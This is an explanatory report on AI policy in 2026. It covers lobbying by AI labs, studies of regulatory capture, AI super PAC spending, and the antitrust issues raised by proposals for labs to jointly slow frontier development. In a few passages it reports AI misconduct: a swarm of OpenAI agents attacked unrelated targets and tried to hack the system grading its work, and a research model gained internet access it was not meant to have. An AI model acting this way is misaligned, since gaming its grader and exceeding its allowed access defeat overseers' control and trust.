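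Meta's and OpenAI's positions since 2024 are closer to what a company seeking weak rules would choose. OpenAI now accepts compulsory tests, but it wants developers to make the final decision on releases and federal law to override state laws on frontier safety. A company that wanted no rules would not volunteer for compulsory tests, but California and New York had already passed laws when OpenAI took this position, so it may have preferred a federal rule it could accept.

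Anthropic's positions are most consistent with a sincere concern about safety, because it supports giving the government a power that could stop Anthropic's own releases. Some of its positions fit less well, such as its request for weaker enforcement in SB 1047, though it argued that the original version would have worked badly. Its proposals could also help it commercially, since it already runs many of the tests it wants the law to require.

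Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive when they talk to officials in private.

### What policy experts told researchers

To learn about this private influence from people who had seen it, Wei and his colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The experts they interviewed came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and most were American. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

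| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Some experts cited company safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as an example of how companies steer the discussion. They worried that lawmakers would start from what companies already did instead of asking what the public needed. Anthropic describes much the same influence as a success of its policy.

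Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought AI developers had not yet built profitable businesses to protect. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason is weaker today, because by June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning large share sales, as reported by WYSU (2026), an American public radio station.

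A former congressional staffer said a large company could gain from a law that requires what it already does, because its competitors would have to spend money to catch up and it would not. This resembles the strategy of raising rivals' costs, but the staffer was explaining a possible motive and did not show that any lab had succeeded.

Wei and colleagues call a policy regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence helped to cause that harm. By that definition, lobbying for a good law is not capture. To support his charge against Anthropic, Sacks would have to show both that SB 53 harms the public and that the company's lobbying helped to cause the harm. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about the industry's influence.

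Seventeen interviews can reveal channels of influence that leave no public record, but the number of interviewees who mentioned a channel does not measure its strength. A single private meeting might change a bill more than years of research funding. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so they heard about the companies' motives only from outsiders. They also finished before the main fight over SB 1047, and did not ask anyone to measure what a rule had cost a small developer.

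### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for industry influence in news coverage. They presented the study at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They first listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials, exaggerating what a technology can do, and organising small companies to oppose a rule.

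The team then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms. It drew 25 at random from a collection it had built while studying capture. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two researchers read each article separately and discussed their disagreements.

The articles contained 249 instances, 79 in the first group (about 3.2 per article) and 170 in the Reuters articles (about 2.3 per article). Only 11 articles contained none. The most common justification for industry influence was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%.

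These figures depend heavily on how Birhane and colleagues chose their articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Their search for Reuters articles also favoured stories about large technology companies and regulation, so the study cannot show how common capture is in AI policy as a whole. They say they did not try to measure its extent.

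The two researchers who read the articles also judged them differently. Before discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Discussion corrected simple mistakes, but another team might have resolved the disagreements differently.

The study also uses a much broader idea of capture than Stigler did. It counts cases in which a company ignores copyright or privacy law, even if no regulator has changed a rule in the company's favour. Such conduct may be wrong and may give large companies an advantage, but it is different from writing a law that shuts out competitors. News articles rarely contain the data needed to show that a law had this effect, such as how many small developers left the market after it came into force.

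The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises three of his reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials therefore need the labs' advice, and the labs have the resources to give a lot of it.

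Metcalf's argument gives lawmakers a reason to be careful, but it does not show that any particular AI law is captured. The same three conditions could produce rules that are too weak or that burden small companies. In either case, a regulator with its own technical staff would depend less on company advice.

### China as an argument against rules

Grantmakers at a technology foundation told Wei and his colleagues that companies regularly used competition with China to argue against regulation. Abiri (2025) examines this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

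The labs have described AI to the American government as an international competition. In March 2025 OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China. The ban did not become law.

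Abiri argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if three assumptions are true:

- A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- Safety rules slow innovation considerably. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.
- A faster country is safer even without the rules. He replies that enemies and criminals would soon have the same dangerous abilities, with fewer safeguards in place.

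The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public American models in December 2026. But a small lead can be a reason to hurry. A 30-day government review would use up about a third of that lead, and a few months could matter a great deal if AI begins to speed up its own development.

The evidence that rules do little to slow innovation is weaker. Much of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to software. The studies of Europe's privacy law suggest that rules can discourage new products, though frontier AI laws cover far fewer companies.

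Abiri also thinks the argument persists because it suits technology companies that want to avoid oversight. This accusation about motive needs the same kind of evidence as Sacks's accusation against Anthropic. OpenAI benefits if Congress fears China, but its leaders may fear China too. Anthropic also cites China, but it does so to ask for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would restrict foreign competitors.

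### Two networks of campaign groups

Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Public First, founded to oppose Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards.

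The writer Molly White tracks both networks in her newsletter, Citation Needed. The table combines the newsletter's *Leading the Future*, which covers the election, with its *Public First*, which omits that network's final spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | At least $23.3 million in 14 races |
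| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to an affiliated non-profit; Anthropic staff, $3.2 million to the super PACs |
| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Brockman's donations were personal, so they do not prove that OpenAI shares all of the network's aims. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First.

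Both networks also have non-profit arms that can keep their donors secret. Public First's arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's $20 million would be about a quarter of that total. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) named Anthropic as the group's only disclosed donor, so the public does not know who gave most of the rest.

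*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit Public First Action millions of dollars on condition that it did not spend them on elections. The donation may still free up other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action helps fund the super PACs in its network, and gave them $1 million on one day in February.

Leading the Future had the larger campaign fund, but its opponents spent more at first. Fortune (2026) reported a June count in which groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million. Different groups of wealthy AI investors and employees were funding each side, so it is misleading to describe the campaign as the whole AI industry against regulation.

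### Who speaks for start-ups?

Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and often speaks for them, as it did when it opposed SB 1047. But according to WYSU's report, the firm also invests in OpenAI, so it can profit from both start-ups and one of the largest labs they compete with.

The two interests can conflict. A law that applied only to the largest labs would spare most of the firm's start-ups but impose costs on OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act comes close to this because its revenue threshold is high. Leading the Future nevertheless spent more against Bores, who co-authored the act, than on any other candidate.

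Start-ups' direct compliance costs cannot explain that choice. The network's donors might fear that New York will later extend the law to smaller companies, or that many different state laws will make it harder for start-ups to grow. They might also want to protect OpenAI. Their public arguments do not show which reason mattered most. A lawmaker who hears from such an investor would do well to consult start-ups whose backers have not invested in a large lab.

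The investors behind the other network have similar conflicts. Anthropic's employees usually own shares in the company, and stricter rules could raise or lower the value of those shares. Citation Needed reports suspicions that Anthropic supports policies that would help its business. Donations by Anthropic's staff are consistent with self-interest, but people who sincerely fear AI would make the same donations.

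### The race in New York

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District. In the Democratic primary that June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

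Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores, who co-wrote a state AI law, out of Congress, but the winner did not oppose regulation. Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and still lost. Many voters may have made their choice for reasons unrelated to AI.

Campaign money can affect legislation without deciding an election. Leading the Future's founders modelled it on Fairshake, a network that the cryptocurrency industry built to reward friendly politicians and punish critics. A state legislator who sees millions of dollars in attack advertisements against Bores may decide not to propose an AI bill. This effect could be large but is hard to measure, because there is little evidence of bills that legislators decided not to write.

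The effect could also be the opposite. After his defeat, Bores said his wealthy opponents had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" but had instead learned how ready people were to resist. The $20 million that Public First Action raised around the time of the primary is some evidence for this, though donations do not measure voter support.

### The November results

The two networks became more cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI groups' direct election spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become, particularly because of data centres and the threat to jobs.

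Leading the Future made one large exception when its committees spent about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 seats by then.

These losses do not prove that voters rejected the groups' views on AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night, so Republicans lost many close races regardless of who supported them. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters named other issues, including corruption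 and the cost of living.

Voters were clearest about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But a voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices and have no opinion about testing frontier models, so these results are weak evidence of whether the public supports the FRONTIER Act or Amodei's proposals.

A group's overall win rate is even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending small sums on safe candidates made its record look impressive. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway.

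Spending on safe seats can still make sense for a lobbying group, because the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. Public First spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who joined two Democrats in November to publish an outline for an AI safety bill. That spending may have encouraged her, or the network may have chosen her because she already agreed with it. Her vote on a bill that Anthropic supported and Public First's other donors opposed would be more informative, but Anthropic and those donors rarely disagree in public about AI law.

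## Proposals to slow development together, and antitrust law

On 12 September 2026, while the FRONTIER Act was pending in Congress, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the leading labs slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four customers sued all four companies. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and has no general exception for those meant to keep people safe.

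### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because researchers would have learned little from studying models that could not yet act on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI systems have done more of the work of building their successors, and progress has become much faster. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

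Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet, although he offers this as a personal forecast. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
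2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a lab is unlikely to slow down on a competitor's word alone. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them.

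Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, and the hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because satellite images can show missile silos but not what a data centre is computing.

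The third step has made little progress. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had just agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

In November Amodei proposed that Congress write much of the plan into law. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and the pace of frontier development in general. If Congress set the pace, the labs would not have to agree on it among themselves, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

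### The waiver and Altman's reply

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He suggested that the government mediate between the labs or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Two days later Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

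The two chief executives may both be right, since current law lets labs do much safety work together. OpenAI, for example, can let METR into its offices without anyone's permission. But an agreement on how fast each lab may improve its models could violate antitrust law.

### The class action

The lawsuit, Buist v. Anthropic, is before a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages, which American law grants to plaintiffs who win such cases.

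The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows the companies went ahead anyway.

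The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get less for their money if the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

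The plaintiffs must first show an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. Four executives said that AI should slow down, which is not a promise to delay any particular model. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that the companies talked privately, but they may have discussed only safety tests.

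Speaking in public does not make such conduct lawful. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only major competitor how the two companies could end a price war. The FTC can act against such an invitation even if nobody accepts it, but private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, must prove acceptance.

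The plaintiffs would also have to prove that they lost something. Anthropic announced a stronger public model, Claude Fable 5.2, less than two months after they sued, and nobody can observe how good that model would have been without the alleged agreement.

No rulings in the case appear to have been reported so far. In a different lawsuit by ChatGPT users, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim against Microsoft (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). That claim concerned Microsoft's insistence that OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a court would treat an agreement between competitors.

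### What antitrust law allows

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal outright, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Companies that fix prices cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", under which an agreement is illegal if it harms competition more than it helps it. An agreement between two labs to share a test of AI models' bioweapons knowledge would come under the rule of reason, and the labs would probably win.

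An agreement to slow AI development resembles an agreement to limit output, but it limits improvement instead, which courts have rarely dealt with. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial, so there is no ruling for later courts to follow. The comparison is also imperfect because the AI labs say their agreement would make the public safer, while the carmakers' alleged agreement made it less safe.

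The Supreme Court considered safety as a defence in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs that might cause buildings to collapse. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the fear was justified. It reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and that an exception for every potentially dangerous product would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

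The labs would face the same difficulty if they defended a slowdown by arguing that competition is making AI dangerous. They could still argue that a joint measure improves competition, for instance because common safety tests help little-known developers win customers' trust.

Antitrust law does not stop competitors from lobbying together. In the 1961 Noerr case, railway companies had campaigned for laws that would hurt the lorry industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply, even if the railways wanted to destroy their competitors. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, even if the limit would hurt smaller developers.

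The protection is weaker when companies try to influence a private standards body. Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988) concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic conduit and wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in the association's electrical code, which many states and cities turned into law. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

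The steel companies had not broken the association's rules, and they argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected the lobbying argument because the association was a private body and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. The jury had put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, an amount that was tripled under antitrust law.

AI standards could produce a similar dispute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan a private standards body, and its rules might require monitoring that an open-weight developer cannot provide. If large labs filled the meetings with supporters to pass that rule, the excluded developer could cite Allied Tube. But the Supreme Court decided that case eight years after the vote on plastic conduit, and few AI start-ups could wait that long.

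The table applies these principles to what the labs have done or proposed. No court has yet ruled on a safety slowdown in AI.

| Conduct | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One lab decides by itself to delay a model | Lawful |
| Labs warn one another about jailbreaks or attackers | Rule of reason, and usually lawful if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Labs write common safety tests in a standards body | Rule of reason, with the fairness of the process important |
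| Labs jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Protected as lobbying |
| Labs privately agree to delay releases or limit training | High risk, and possibly illegal outright |

If one organisation had evaluators embedded in both Anthropic and OpenAI, it would know both companies' release plans. One of them could carelessly reveal to a lab that it could safely delay its release, so the organisation would need a separate team for each lab and strict confidentiality rules.

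### Reactions to the idea of an exemption

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible, however, because a lab that sincerely wanted to slow down might ask for a law and also for an antitrust exemption to use until Congress passed one. Since a lab might also make both requests to protect its lead, they are weak evidence of its motive.

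The Trump administration went further and accused the companies of "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked only for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. A waiver limited to conversations would pose little threat to smaller developers, but a broad exemption could protect an agreement on how quickly products improve. The administration also opposes slowing AI for other reasons, so its criticism does not come only from concern for competition.

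Senators had been working on narrower measures, and had at one point secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff that would protect labs when they share information about threats. The bill would make exchanges like those in the Frontier Model Forum legally safer, but it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

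In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they accept that labs may need to discuss safety, and they propose a structure for the talks.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. His most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas METR's staff would depend on Anthropic's permission. He adds that if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees sitting next to them, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

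The point about pay is strong, but public funding and random assignment, which worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat, might partly address it. Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab and later proposed a law requiring them.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was willing to consider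 an exemption for explicit coordination.

The experts disagreed about how far existing antitrust law could accommodate cooperation on safety. Some thought the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety work from a cartel. One objected that regulators would then have to weigh lost competition against public safety, which the Professional Engineers decision arguably forbids. This expert also argued that weighing the two is outside the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise.

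### Legal routes short of an exemption

Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. Several existing procedures could reduce their legal risk.

The most direct option is a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Because the department publishes these letters, a small developer could read what the large labs were planning and complain if the plan would exclude it.

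A letter does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing. State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, and most can also sue under their own state's law. A lab that wanted complete protection from such lawsuits would therefore still need an act of Congress.

Regulators could also publish general guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Congress added a narrow exemption for such sharing a year later. Warnings about dangerous AI behaviour are similar enough to this information that the same approach could cover them, but neither measure allowed companies to agree on how fast to develop their products.

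The Defense Production Act already provides a stronger option for emergencies. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, supervise their meetings and give them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. The same power might suit a short joint pause after a serious AI accident. However, the president would first have to determine that there was a direct threat to national defence, and the Trump administration has shown no wish to slow AI down.

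For smaller developers, the conditions attached to any permission to coordinate matter more than the procedure for granting it. They would be safer if any affected developer could attend meetings or comment, officials kept a public record, the labs could not discuss prices or customers, and the permission expired after a fixed period. Without such conditions, even a sincere agreement among three labs could turn their own methods into the industry's rules.

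### The White House accord

On 29 September the White House chose a voluntary arrangement. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for his AI company and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

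- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

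The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord mentions that its measures might one day become law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that his vice-president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

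The signatories drew different conclusions from the accord. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Its use of outside auditors is close to Amodei's first step, although they would not necessarily have an employee's access. The accord does not limit the speed of development.

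The president's signature also does not protect the companies from antitrust claims. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that companies do not gain immunity just because officials knew of and approved their arrangement. Only Congress can grant immunity. If the regular meetings moved from safety standards to release dates, the six companies could face the same accusation as before, and a plaintiff would have more documents to request.

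The accord does not bind small developers, and a start-up far behind the frontier has no reason to copy it. A well-funded challenger might have to copy it if banks or government departments began to expect all four layers from their suppliers. It would then need a second safety team, an outside auditor and enough independent directors to form a committee.

### Pauses by single companies

A lab that slows down on its own does not need an antitrust exemption, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. OpenAI slowed down on its own twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, as Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier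 AI risk*, from November, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI's September pause was a response to a containment failure, and it ended once the company had changed its safeguards. Any company might stop work to fix a security problem, so the pause is weak evidence that a lab would let its competitors gain on it to support a general slowdown.

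Anthropic's delay fits Amodei's proposal better. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to give staff time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

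In early December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Nobody can check this modelled forecast directly, but such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not promised to stop.

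The estimate supports Amodei's argument for coordination, because one lab can delay its own model for six weeks without delaying the field by nearly as much. It also makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic gave up some time while preparing to sell shares, which is more than most companies would do, but a delay that hardly changes the race may not cost the company much. A longer delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be stronger evidence.

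### Time to catch up, or a frozen ranking?

The effect of a joint slowdown on competition depends on who has to slow down and where smaller developers get their improvements. Critics expect it to protect the leading companies. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat". But a slowdown that binds only the leaders would give other developers time to catch up.

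Suppose a challenger is 6 months behind the leading labs and normally improves as fast as they do. The table measures progress in months of work at that normal speed.

| What happens for a year | Leaders' progress | Challenger's progress | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone continues as before | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Only the leaders slow to half speed | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the leaders slow, but half of the challenger's progress comes from copying them | 6 | 9 | 3 |
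| Everyone slows to half speed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody slows, and automated research doubles the leaders' speed | 24 | 12 | 18 |

If only the leaders slow down, the challenger catches up within the year. It gains less if it relies on the leaders' published methods or on distillation, because slower leaders produce less for it to copy. If everyone slows to half speed, the gap stays at 6 months of normal progress, but the challenger needs a year to cover it. This freezes the ranking, as critics fear, and would benefit the leaders commercially.

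The last row shows the situation that worries Amodei. If AI research speeds up mainly at labs with the best internal models and the most chips, smaller developers may fall much further behind even without any rule. In the example, a speed limit that only prevented the doubling would leave the challenger 6 months behind instead of 18. The same limit could therefore seem to protect the leading labs when compared with today's market, but to help their competitors when compared with the market Amodei expects. Which comparison to use depends on how soon automated research gives its owners a large lead, and forecasters disagree about that.

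Amodei's second step concerns frontier companies in democratic countries, so it would not directly bind most small developers or any Chinese ones. If all the leading American companies delayed their next releases by six weeks while China's Moonshot kept its pace, Moonshot's 93-day lag behind them would shrink by nearly half. That would benefit start-ups that build on Moonshot's models, but American officials would probably see it as a reason to reject the slowdown or to extend its limits to more companies.

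Slower development would also affect downstream developers. A start-up that builds on Claude has to retest its product whenever the model changes, so it would have to do this less often if releases slowed. But it would also wait longer for abilities its customers want, and the labs could use the time to build competing products.

The labs could also slow their public releases but keep improving the models they use themselves. Smaller developers would then seem to catch up while the real gap grew. Embedded evaluators could see this if the agreement covered internal models and let the evaluators report what they found.

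Any joint limit would be hard to sustain, since each lab would gain customers by breaking it. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compares the idea to the oil exporters' cartel and notes that Zuckerberg does not want to join one. Meta could take customers from the labs that slowed down, which would push them to abandon the limit or ask the government to impose it on everyone. A compulsory limit would be more likely to hold but also more likely to restrict challengers, so smaller developers would need an exemption until they reached the frontier.
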